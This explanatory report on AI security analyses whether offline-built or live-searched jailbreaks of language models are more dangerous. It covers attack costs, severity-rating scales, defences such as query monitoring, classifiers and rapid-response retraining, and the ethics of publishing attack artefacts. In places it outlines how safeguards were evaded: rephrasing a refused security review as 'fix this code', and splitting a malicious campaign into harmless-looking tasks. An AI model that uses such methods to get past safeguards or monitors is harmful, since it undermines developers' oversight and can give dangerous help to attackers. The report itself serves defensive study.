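Companies can't see attacks being built offline, but these attacks often fail on the best-defended models. Live attacks sometimes succeed against those models, though the company's logs record them. People could reasonably argue that either kind is more dangerous, but both arguments depend heavily on what happens after the attack is built.

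### The argument that offline attacks are worse

The argument has four premises:

1. The target's owner can't see anyone building the attack.
2. The author pays to build it once, however many people use it.
3. Those later users need no skill.
4. One attack may work on many companies' products.

If all of this is true, a company and its competitors may first hear of an attack when thousands of people are already using it.

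An attack made offline stays secret only until people start using it. If 10,000 people paste the same prompt into a chatbot, the developer receives 10,000 nearly identical messages. Secrecy also leaves the author unsure whether the attack works, because it has never been tried on the target. For example, most of the dialogues that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed on Claude Opus 4.7 failed, despite their top scores on the surrogate.

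Live attacks can also spread their cost over many users if the result is reusable, and reusing an attack sometimes saves little money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken. Sharing a finished attack saves the most money on models like Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but transferred attacks are also least likely to work on them.

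Anthropic distinguishes expertise in prompting language models from expertise in the harmful task. Later users of a finished prompt do not need the first kind, but they do need the second unless the model's answers are good enough to use as they are. If only two of ten answers are right, for example, the user has to be able to identify those two.

The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension combined a prompt anyone can copy with manual work that took skill. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who explained on her own site what the testers had done. When Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues, they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts that test the fixes.

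The claim that one attack works on many products is the weakest of the four, because attacks transfer unevenly. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on jailbreaks at AISI, compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about ten minutes with a public attack they already knew. The newer one took them more than seven hours. The time also varied between companies' latest models, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. However, CyberScoop's September 2026 interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* covers jailbreaks that its guest found on small open-weight models and that transferred directly to frontier systems.

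A shared prompt is therefore likely to work on several weakly defended products and fail on the strongest ones. Companies can measure this exposure cheaply. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, applies widely known jailbreaks to a system and reports a "resilience gap", the drop in the share of acceptable answers under attack. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that tests, among other things, whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Neither test is designed to show what a determined attacker could find by searching for new attacks.

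### The argument that live attacks are worse

The opposite argument has three premises:

1. Live attacks succeed on hardened systems where transferred attacks fail.
2. A live attacker can adapt when the developer fixes the flaw.
3. The finished attack can often be reused, so it can spread as easily as one built offline.

There is strong evidence that live attacks can beat hardened systems. Davies said in late 2025 that his team had broken every model it had tested. CNAS reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

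But AISI's testers are specialists, and most people with live access do much worse. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind its new classifiers. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with it. Four teams passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. A later version of the defence did better. In a test cited by CNAS, about 198,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak, though testers found narrower ones.

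Live attackers can adapt, but each adaptation risks detection. After Amazon's researchers reported their technique, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks it in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Someone who had only copied the technique would then be stuck. Someone able to search for a variant could do so, but the search would raise new flags, and the developer would have a better idea of what to look for. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Davies expects both sides to keep improving, with attacks becoming more complex wherever attackers are dedicated.

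AISI's universal jailbreaks support the third premise, although other live attacks, such as steered conversations, may be useless to anyone but their author. More importantly, if live attacks are dangerous because other people can copy the results, much of their danger comes from copying, which also makes offline attacks dangerous.

In both arguments, the worst case is a jailbreak that somebody finds by live search on a hardened system and then posts. The arguments differ on how often that happens. If the people who have the resources for a long search nearly always keep the result to themselves or report it, public prompts will work mainly on weaker products. If even a few of them post what they find, the distinction between offline and live attacks matters much less.

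### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a prompt copied from a forum works on 5% of tries, that the company flags every failed try, and that it closes an account after three flags. If the tries are independent, the chance that a user succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

Out of 10,000 users, about 1,426 would succeed. If the company instead allowed everyone 20 tries, about 6,415 would.

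Suppose another attacker runs a live search that raises 330,000 flags. Under the same rule, the attacker would need 110,000 accounts, which would cost $110,000 even at a dollar each. That is more than 300 times the roughly $330 that AISI spent on queries to beat Anthropic's classifiers. Closing accounts can therefore make a live search far more expensive, but it only reduces the success of people who share a prompt.

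If everyone using the copied prompt stopped after one success, they would still trigger about 27,000 flags in total, and 8,574 users would lose their accounts.

The number of successful users depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Successful users out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| **Each try has an independent 5% chance** | 1,426 |
| **One request in ten gives way half the time, the rest never** | 875 |
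| **One request in twenty always gives way, the rest never** | 500 |
| **Each user needs two forbidden answers** | 140 |
| **A fix arrives after the first 1,000 users** | 156 |
| **The prompt comes from a live search and works half the time** | 8,750 |

In the second and third rows, the prompt still works on 5% of tries on average, but retrying helps less, or not at all, because the result depends mostly on what the user asked. Anthropic's prompt-injection figures suggest that real attempts are closer to this than to independent tries. Retrying can also help more than it would if tries were independent. If users learned from each refusal and raised their chances from 5% to 10% and then 15%, about 2,730 would succeed.

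The fourth row again assumes independent tries, but success now requires more than one answer, as many harmful projects do. A user who needs two answers before the third flag will usually fail, and only about 12 users in 10,000 would get three. This is why Davies reserves the term "universal jailbreak" for a method that keeps working through the many interactions a harmful process requires.

In the fifth row, the fix stops 99% of the tries that would otherwise have succeeded. About 143 people succeed before it arrives, and about 13 of the remaining 9,000 succeed afterwards. A fix also hurts the live attacker, who may have to start again. If the fix arrived halfway through the search and made all the earlier work useless, the attacker would need 165,000 accounts in total.

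In the last row, the live attacker finishes the search and posts the resulting prompt. The 110,000 accounts then come to fewer than 13 for each of the 8,750 users who succeed, and that number falls further if more people copy the prompt.

The 5% in the example is close to the rates measured for some current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests models with attacks drawn from public competitions. The chance of getting help with chemical weapons in one attempt was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, about 1,614 users in 10,000 would succeed on Gemini 4 Neon under the three-flag rule, and about 414 would on GPT-6.2 Astra.

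These counts treat every success as equally harmful, which is unrealistic. A prompt that gets forbidden but only mildly harmful answers for 1,426 people may do less damage than one successful attack by a capable group on a model that can find new software vulnerabilities.

### What real attackers do

For years, researchers in adversarial machine learning studied attacks that few criminals seemed to use. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes work by Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry, who summed up their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." They could not identify anyone who had computed gradients in a real attack.

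Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) made the same point about software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders can't access its gradients, and its operators don't let them query it. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the view that the most practical attacks are simple blind changes, which need no queries or knowledge of the model. Such attacks count as offline-generated, but they involve no surrogate and almost no expense.

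Some reported attacks on real products are poor evidence of what criminals do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE's catalogue. In some, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to attack it.

Attackers can still search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could make random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best, much as Square Attack does with images. All of this work concerns classifiers, whereas a person who wants to jailbreak a chatbot only needs to type.

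Reports on language models suggest that real attackers use simple methods and sometimes copy them. In January 2025 Google reported that hackers had tried public jailbreak prompts on its Gemini models, without success. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, with little human involvement in much of the work. The group told the model that the work was defensive security testing and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. Other attackers could easily borrow that approach, although it doesn't depend on a single prompt that they could copy.

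Two cases are too few to show which kind of attack causes more harm, and companies can report only the misuse they detect. They can easily notice a copied prompt that fails, but they may never detect a careful attacker who succeeds, and they won't detect someone using an open-weight model on their own computer. The most prominent jailbreaks of Fable 5 came from Amazon's researchers, AISI and a hacker who publishes his results, so they show more about what skilled people can do than about what criminals do.

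### How severity scales treat a posted jailbreak

After the dispute over Fable 5, both Anthropic and CNAS proposed ways of rating jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
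- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target or task it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and prompting skill a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the flaw. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 however widely it has spread. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives one of Anthropic's examples of this, a database attack of a kind found in common tutorials.

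The same jailbreak's capability score can change over time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have given an attacker something new then, but the same output would earn no points today because every scanner detects the flaw.

CNAS proposes four axes for the US government to use in assessing jailbreaks, but gives no numbers. Universality is the range of requests the jailbreak works for. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long agent task. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting answers are. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from a single expert team to the general public, when the prompt is easy to find.

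Suppose a tester finds one prompt that makes a company's model give expert help with many kinds of cyberattack. The tester reports it in confidence, and somebody later posts the prompt online.

| Axis | Reported in confidence | Posted online |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain (Anthropic)** | 4, the maximum | 4 |
| **Breadth (Anthropic)** | High | High |
| **Ease of weaponization (Anthropic)** | High | High |
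| **Discoverability (Anthropic)** | 0 | Full marks |
| **Universality (CNAS)** | Many requests in one field | Many requests in one field |
| **Depth (CNAS)** | Single exchange | Single exchange |
| **Unlocks (CNAS)** | Severe | Severe |
| **Diffusion (CNAS)** | One expert team | Prompt available to anyone |

Posting the prompt changes only one axis on each scale. Once posted, the prompt would resemble another example Mitchell describes, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which Anthropic rates CJS-4. Before posting, its total score would be lower, and it might fall into a lower band unless the assessors chose to raise its rating.

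Both scales capture some of the consequences of whether an attack was built offline or live, though neither has an axis for it. Suppose somebody publishes a search method but no finished prompt, and the method takes hundreds of thousands of queries. On Anthropic's scale it would get the top score for discoverability but a low score for ease of weaponization, since each user would have to run the search. A finished prompt would score highly on both. CNAS makes a similar distinction within diffusion, ranking an openly published technique one step below an openly published prompt.

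Anthropic gives a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work a score of 0 on discoverability, regardless of who found it. That makes sense if a trusted tester did the work, but the score is too low if a hostile group did and is keeping the jailbreak secret, because that group is the most likely to use it. Assessors could raise the final level at their discretion, but nothing in the formula would lead them to.

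Both scales also omit transfer between companies' models. Anthropic's breadth axis covers tasks and targets of attack, and CNAS's universality axis covers requests. CNAS wants the government to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models across the industry, but its scale has no axis for the result. A prompt that works on one chatbot could therefore get the same rating as one that works on ten.

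Anthropic modelled its proposal partly on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each software flaw a score from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that CVSS scores became a poor guide to what to fix first, because they leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. Security teams now combine them with other measures, including one that estimates the chance of exploitation within the next 30 days. Neither jailbreak scale includes a comparable estimate.

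Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer an independent standards group to run it. For now, the industry is still leading. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had proposed its own CVSS-style system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

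Even if a jailbreak had a widely trusted score, whoever deploys the model would still have to assess some of the risk. The same prompt might make a customer-service chatbot say something embarrassing, and make an agent with access to a company's production systems shut those systems down.

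## Defences against each kind, and how long a fixed attack keeps working

A developer can try to stop people from building attacks, make the model resist attacks built elsewhere, or block a known attack before it spreads. Most defences do only one of these. For example, a company that monitors its traffic closely may still be vulnerable to an image altered offline, and a model trained to resist such images may fail against anyone who can query it a thousand times.

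### Making queries scarce and uninformative

The simplest way to hinder a live search is to limit how many queries each account can send. AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries. With a limit of 1,000 a day, one account would need almost two years, but 100 accounts would need less than a week. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to open more accounts. Identity checks make this harder. If every account requires a new phone number or credit card, an attacker who keeps losing accounts has to keep paying to replace them.

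*Blacklight* recommends rejecting suspicious queries instead of closing accounts, because well-funded attackers can get new accounts in bulk and a ban is a harsh penalty for a customer the company flagged by mistake. If the company only rejects the query, that customer loses one answer.

Companies can also make each answer less useful to an attacker. Hiding a classifier's scores made Ilyas and colleagues' attack need more than 200 times as many queries, though it still usually succeeded. Companies can also add a little random noise to every input, so that the answers to two similar queries may differ because of the noise rather than the attacker's changes. When Sitawarin and colleagues tested this on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, 1,000 queries of Square Attack cut its accuracy from 96.3% to 0.2% without noise. Adding noise kept accuracy under attack at 66.2%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered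 pictures to 89.2%.

### Recognising a search from its queries

An attacker who adjusts a picture step by step sends long runs of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used this pattern to detect such searches. They trained a small network to turn each picture into 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar numbers even if one has been rotated or brightened. The system stores each account's recent queries in this form and compares every new query with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account. If their average distance from the new query is below a threshold, the system raises an alarm, the company closes the account, and the system clears the stored history. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

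Two label-only attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier eventually succeeded every time, but a gradient-estimating attack set off an average of 6,377 alarms for each altered picture, and Brendel and colleagues' boundary attack set off 288. If the attacker loses an account with every alarm, each altered picture uses up hundreds or thousands of accounts.

Those counts are about as high as the system can produce. It needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and starts over after each alarm, so it can raise at most one alarm every 51 queries. The attacks took about 325,200 and 14,720 queries, and dividing by 51 gives maximums of about 6,376 and 288 alarms.

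An attacker who knows about the detector can disguise the search by shifting, rotating or brightening each query. Chen and colleagues tried several such disguises with the gradient-estimating attack, which still set off at least 100 alarms on average.

The history belongs to one account, however, so an attacker with plenty of accounts can carry on from a new one. *Blacklight* describes a system that compares each query with everyone's recent queries. To do this quickly, it reduces every picture to a fingerprint:

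1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes.
2. It cuts the picture into overlapping strips of 20 or 50 values.
3. It runs each strip through a hash function, a formula that turns the strip into a code from which nobody can work back to the original. A secret number mixed into the formula stops attackers from calculating the codes themselves.
4. It keeps 50 of the codes, chosen by a fixed rule.

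Two nearly identical pictures share most of their codes. The system flags a query if it shares more than 25 codes with any earlier query.

In tests of five attacks on four image-classification tasks, the system detected every attack, after an average of seven queries or fewer for all but the boundary attack, which took 19 to 48. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Against the older system, attackers who continued after each alarm succeeded 78% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, because that system flagged fewer than 2% of their queries.

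A patient attacker could stop at each rejection and resume when the system next clears its records. If it clears them daily, the fastest attack would take about three years. Attacks that need very few queries are a more serious problem. The researchers simulated them by keeping only a sample of each attack's queries. With 100 queries per attack, the system detected at least 90% of attacks of every type, but with 10, the rate ranged from 31% to 100%.

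Later work, including *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), weakened the case for this kind of detection. A system that catches more attacks also tends to flag more innocent customers, a trade-off that Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues analysed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

Both detectors were designed for images. An altered picture has to stay close to the original, so the attacker's queries resemble one another, and the detectors rely on that resemblance. A jailbreak prompt doesn't have to stay close to an original, so the same reasoning doesn't apply directly to chatbots.

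None of these defences can stop someone from building an attack elsewhere, because the company receives only one query and has no earlier ones to compare it with. Chen and colleagues say that their method cannot detect such attacks "by definition". One query is also within any rate limit. In principle, a system that compares queries across accounts could catch the second and later copies of the same altered picture, but it would let the first through and might flag innocent people who upload the same popular photograph.

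### Training against attacks from public models

A developer who can't watch an attack being built can still guess which surrogates the attacker will use. Sitawarin and colleagues propose PubDef, a method that trains a classifier on pictures altered using public models. In ordinary adversarial training, the developer attacks the model being trained and has to make new attacks as its parameters change. PubDef's training attacks are made using other models, so the developer can make them all before training starts. The researchers estimate that this roughly halves the training time.

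They found that they didn't need to train on every public model. They sorted the models into four groups according to how their developers had trained them:

- normally
- adversarially, with a limit on the change to each pixel
- adversarially, with a limit on the total size of the change
- to cope with blur, noise and other damage to pictures

They took one model from each group as the source of attacks, usually the most robust. Then they checked attacks from all the public models and replaced a source if another model in its group produced stronger attacks. For ImageNet they used only three sources, because public models with a limit on the total change were hard to find.

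The ImageNet test used 264 attacks, made by running 11 methods on each of 24 public models. The table gives the share of pictures that each classifier got right without an attack and under whichever of the 264 attacks worked best against it.

| Classifier | No attack | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| **Best ordinary adversarial training** | 63.0% | 36.2% |
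| **PubDef** | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef was trained on only three of the 264 attacks. The variety of its source models mattered more than their number. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the source model trained to handle corrupted images lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 percentage points, while training on all 24 public models instead of four raised it by only about one point.

Another defence combines several models designed to differ from one another, in the hope that an attack that fools one will fail on the rest. Two such defences, both with adversarial training added, classified 59.6% and 66.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 88.6% for PubDef. Their models differ from one another, but not necessarily from the public models an attacker would use.

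PubDef protects only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and it does little against live searches. After 1,000 queries of Square Attack, a PubDef classifier got 8.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures right. Adding random noise to its inputs raised this to 79.8%, more than either defence achieved alone. An attacker could also train a private surrogate on the target's answers, and PubDef's training could not have covered attacks from that surrogate.

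### What secrecy is worth

Companies that withhold a model's parameters deny attackers its gradients, but the ImageNet results suggest that this gives very little protection on its own. The best transferred attack fooled the undefended classifier on every picture, even though the attackers didn't have its parameters. PubDef's classifier got 63.0% right while its parameters were secret, but a white-box attack can reduce its accuracy to 0%, so its training protects it only while the parameters stay secret.

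Keeping a language model secret probably protects it less the more closely it resembles public models. The suffix that Yang and colleagues built on one Llama model often worked on a close relative, while those built on Mistral and Qwen models never did. A company that fine-tunes a public model may therefore gain little by keeping the result secret. A model trained from scratch starts with fewer public relatives, but it may gain some even if its weights stay secret, because other developers can train open-weight models on its answers, as Vicuna's developers did with ChatGPT's.

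Keeping a model's weights secret still prevents people from retraining it to stop refusing, even if attacks transferred from other models work. It also means that anyone using the model itself to search for an attack has to do so where the company can watch.

### Screening every exchange

A classifier that screens every exchange can block a harmful answer regardless of where the attack came from. In Anthropic's tests, its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The later version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and adds about 1% to computation on a larger model.

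Getting past such classifiers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Some jailbreaks hide the request in fragments of code or have the model answer in riddles, and the extra work makes its answers worse. Some of these techniques lowered the model's score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to as low as 32%. Others lowered it less, so attackers may find ways to keep more of the model's ability.

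Defenders can also use transfer. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, send each prompt to a very small model before the main model sees it. The small model writes 20 draft responses, and a classifier checks them. If it flags more than 15% as harmful, the system blocks the prompt. The defence can work even when a jailbreak built for a large model succeeds only some of the time on the small one, because harmless prompts almost never produce harmful drafts.

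The method missed an average of 32.4% fewer jailbreaks than the same classifier reading only the prompt, and both judged 98% of harmless prompts correctly. The reduction was 57% for GCG attacks but less than 8% for AutoDAN, a method that writes readable prompts. Cai and colleagues think it would be difficult to write a jailbreak that works on the main model but not on the small one. The competition results discussed earlier give this some support, since attacks that beat the most resistant model usually worked on weaker ones too.

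### Learning from the first few examples

A company can easily block exact copies of a public jailbreak, but users can get around a simple filter by changing a few words. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried to block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing a single example. They had a language model summarise how the example worked and write up to 1,000 similar prompts for other harmful requests. They then used these variants, mixed with an equal number of harmless prompts, to train the classifier that screens incoming prompts.

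The tests covered six jailbreak techniques and three language models. After the classifier had learned from one example of each technique, the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by an average of 99.6%. For modified versions, such as a request in Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher, it fell by 93.6%. With only the original examples to learn from, the classifier let through about 12% of attacks across both groups, compared with 1.3% when it had the full set of generated variants. Filters that look for patterns in the text also did well on the original techniques but much worse on the modified ones.

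All five methods that Peng and colleagues tried made the system refuse more harmless requests. The retrained classifier caused the smallest increase, which they call minimal. They had adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady, and its harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts. A live service receives more varied requests, so the increase there could be larger.

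*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used in its product since April 2026. For each new threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new style of jailbreak, many of the harmless examples use the same style, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the style itself.

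Updating a classifier can reduce wrong refusals as well as missed attacks. Before one update, Sangfor's classifier caught 97.4% of harmful prompts written as role-play, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Afterwards it caught 97.7% and wrongly blocked 1.7%. For prompts about gambling, the share of harmful ones caught rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, and the share of harmless ones blocked fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. These rates are for prompts resembling the new threat, so they don't show how often the classifier wrongly blocks ordinary traffic.

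An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats and failed on attacks in a language rare in training data. Sangfor employees co-wrote the study. The update time is also counted only from when staff begin to confirm a threat, so customers may have been exposed for longer.

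How quickly a company notices an attack can therefore matter as much as how quickly it retrains. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a system that updates itself when it receives prompts unlike those it was trained on. In Ming and colleagues' comparison, the system never reacted to two new kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked ordinary. The system in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead searches regularly for new research papers on jailbreaks and stores the methods they describe.

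Defenders can also detect a reusable jailbreak by testing it with other harmful requests. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that does this when a prompt has produced a harmful response. It replaces the original request in the prompt with each of ten other harmful requests and sends the results to a test model. If the responses cover at least five kinds of harm, the prompt is probably a universal jailbreak, even if it is unlike any seen before. The monitor missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, with false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts.

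Rapid response suits harms that build up over many exchanges, since it always lets some attacks through before it adapts. Peng and colleagues warn that it may not be enough if a single answer could cause a disaster. They didn't test it against attackers who know how it works, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that such attackers would do considerably better.

### How long public jailbreaks last

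There is little direct evidence on how long a published jailbreak keeps working. In the best-known early study, *"Do Anything Now"* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites. Five of the prompts succeeded in about 95% of tests on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. Companies evidently did little at the time to block even widely shared prompts.

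Piet and colleagues studied much the same period from the defender's side, using 3,900 jailbreak attempts dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data and left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They also retrained the detector every week on its own judgements, without new human labels. With false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while the unchanged one missed about 4%.

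The detector could keep up because popular jailbreaks changed slowly, and new ones were largely based on old ones. The study measures how well detectors work over time, but not how long each prompt kept working. Most of the attempts were also simulated. The researchers took 76 prompts from a website where users voted for jailbreaks, and used the votes to estimate how popular each prompt was on a given day.

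More recent tests tried old attacks on new models. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a follow-up test in which four older attack methods never succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol, while a newer one that the researchers had already disclosed still sometimes worked. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed also worked less often on Gemini 3 Pro than on its predecessor, though contestants had developed some of them against the older model.

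These tests can't separate the effect of blocking known attacks from the effect of better training in general. They also provide little evidence of how long an attack keeps working on a single model. A company can now respond to an attack on its model much faster than in 2023, as Anthropic did after the Fable 5 report, but a prompt that nobody reports and few people use could keep working much longer.

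### Fixed attacks and changing models

Face-recognition cloaks are fixed attacks that people use to protect their privacy, and they have the same weakness as published jailbreaks. A cloak is a small change that someone makes to the pixels of a photograph before posting it. If a company trains a face-recognition model on the photograph, the cloak is meant to stop the model from recognising that person in other pictures. This is technically poisoning, because it acts through the training data.

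Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested two cloaking programs, Fawkes and LowKey, in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). A company could defeat the cloaks by using the same programs to cloak other pictures and training its model on them to recognise faces despite the cloaks. It could also wait for better face-recognition models, which the old cloaks no longer fooled. People could cloak their new photographs differently, but they couldn't change the copies a company had already collected.

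A cloak has to work on every future model, because when it fails, the person loses protection for all the photographs that the company has stored. Someone using a jailbreak needs it to work only once to get an answer, and keeps that answer even if the company later blocks the jailbreak.

### Models that can't be patched

An open-weight model stays fixed while attackers adapt. The developer can't change downloaded copies and usually doesn't know where they all are. It can only release a new file, which each user has to choose to install. Users who prefer the old behaviour can keep the old file, or run the new one without any classifier the developer supplies with it. A jailbreak that works on a particular file will keep the same success rate for as long as people run that file with the same settings.

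This makes little difference to someone who runs the model on their own computer to get forbidden answers, because they can retrain it instead. It matters more when a business runs an open-weight model for other people, for example as an agent that reads customers' email. The business can replace the model or add a filter, but it has to find out about the attack and do the work itself. The developer of a closed model can protect every customer by updating one service.

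Attackers can also keep using old copies as surrogates. A developer who trains a new model to resist attacks made on public models has to account for every released version, because an attacker can keep whichever one produces the attacks that transfer best.

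## Arguments for and against publishing attack artefacts

When a researcher publishes a new attack, defenders can test their models against it, but attackers can also use it. How much each side gains depends partly on which artefacts the researcher releases.

### How much work each artefact leaves

The table lists six things a researcher can release, ordered roughly by how much work each leaves for someone who wants to use the attack.

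| Released | Work left with an offline method | Work left with a live method |
|---|---|---|
| **The fact that a flaw exists** | Find the flaw and a way to exploit it | The same, with queries to the target |
| **The class of flaw** | Devise a way to exploit it | The same, with queries to the target |
| **The algorithm** | Write the code, choose surrogates and run it | Write the code, get accounts and send the queries |
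| **Working code** | Choose surrogates and run it | Get accounts and send the queries |
| **A trained attacker model** | Have it write prompts and hope that one works | Have it write prompts, and get accounts to test them |
| **A finished attack string** | Paste it in | Paste it in |

When an attack method needs live access to a model, publishing the finished string saves an attacker the most work. Somebody with complete code for AISI's search would still need the queries and accounts to run it, while somebody with the finished string needs only one query and one account. Withholding the strings therefore leaves attackers with most of the work, even if the code gets out.

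The code for an offline method is nearly as useful to an attacker as an attack string, because anyone with suitable hardware can use it to produce new strings in private. But they can't tell in advance which new strings will transfer, whereas a string already known to transfer can be used as it is.

The order isn't strict. A trained attacker model may stay useful for longer than an attack string, because it can write a new prompt after the developer blocks the old one. Sometimes describing the class of flaw is enough to reveal the whole prompt. Once people heard that Claude Fable 5 would fix security flaws it had refused to look for, they could write the prompt themselves.

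AI agents may be shortening the first few steps towards a working attack. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about software flaws into working exploits. An agent can test each idea on its own copy of open-source software, but it would have to send queries to a closed model, so a hint about a jailbreak probably helps an attacker less than a hint about a software bug.

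### When publication favours attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to judge whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They ask whether each group would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether each can use it. For defenders, they also ask how many people will work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

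People gain most from a publication when they are skilled enough to use its contents but not to discover them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs between artefacts. A scientific insight mainly helps very capable people who had nearly discovered it themselves. Code helps less capable people, since experts could write their own from the paper. A trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one. By the same reasoning, a finished jailbreak helps anyone who can copy and paste it.

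Publishing a software flaw after warning the company that makes the software often improves security, because the company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

Locks are an example that counts against publishing attacks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

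Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI can deceive people by exploiting habits that nobody can patch. For example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, relying on the habit of recognising people by their voices. This reason applies only weakly to jailbreaks, because a developer can change the model that a jailbreak exploits.

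Fixes spread easily for closed models but not for open-weight models. Both are harder to fix completely than ordinary software, because blocking one jailbreak doesn't remove the weakness behind it. A prompt could therefore be fairly safe to publish if it worked only on a closed model that now blocks it, but unsafe if it also works on a popular open-weight model.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only security. They say that a decision to publish should also take into account the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of what laboratories do.

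### The case for withholding

People who want to withhold an artefact can argue that others could use it without skill, that attackers wouldn't soon find it themselves, that the researcher can tell defenders about it privately, and that misuse would come faster than a fix.

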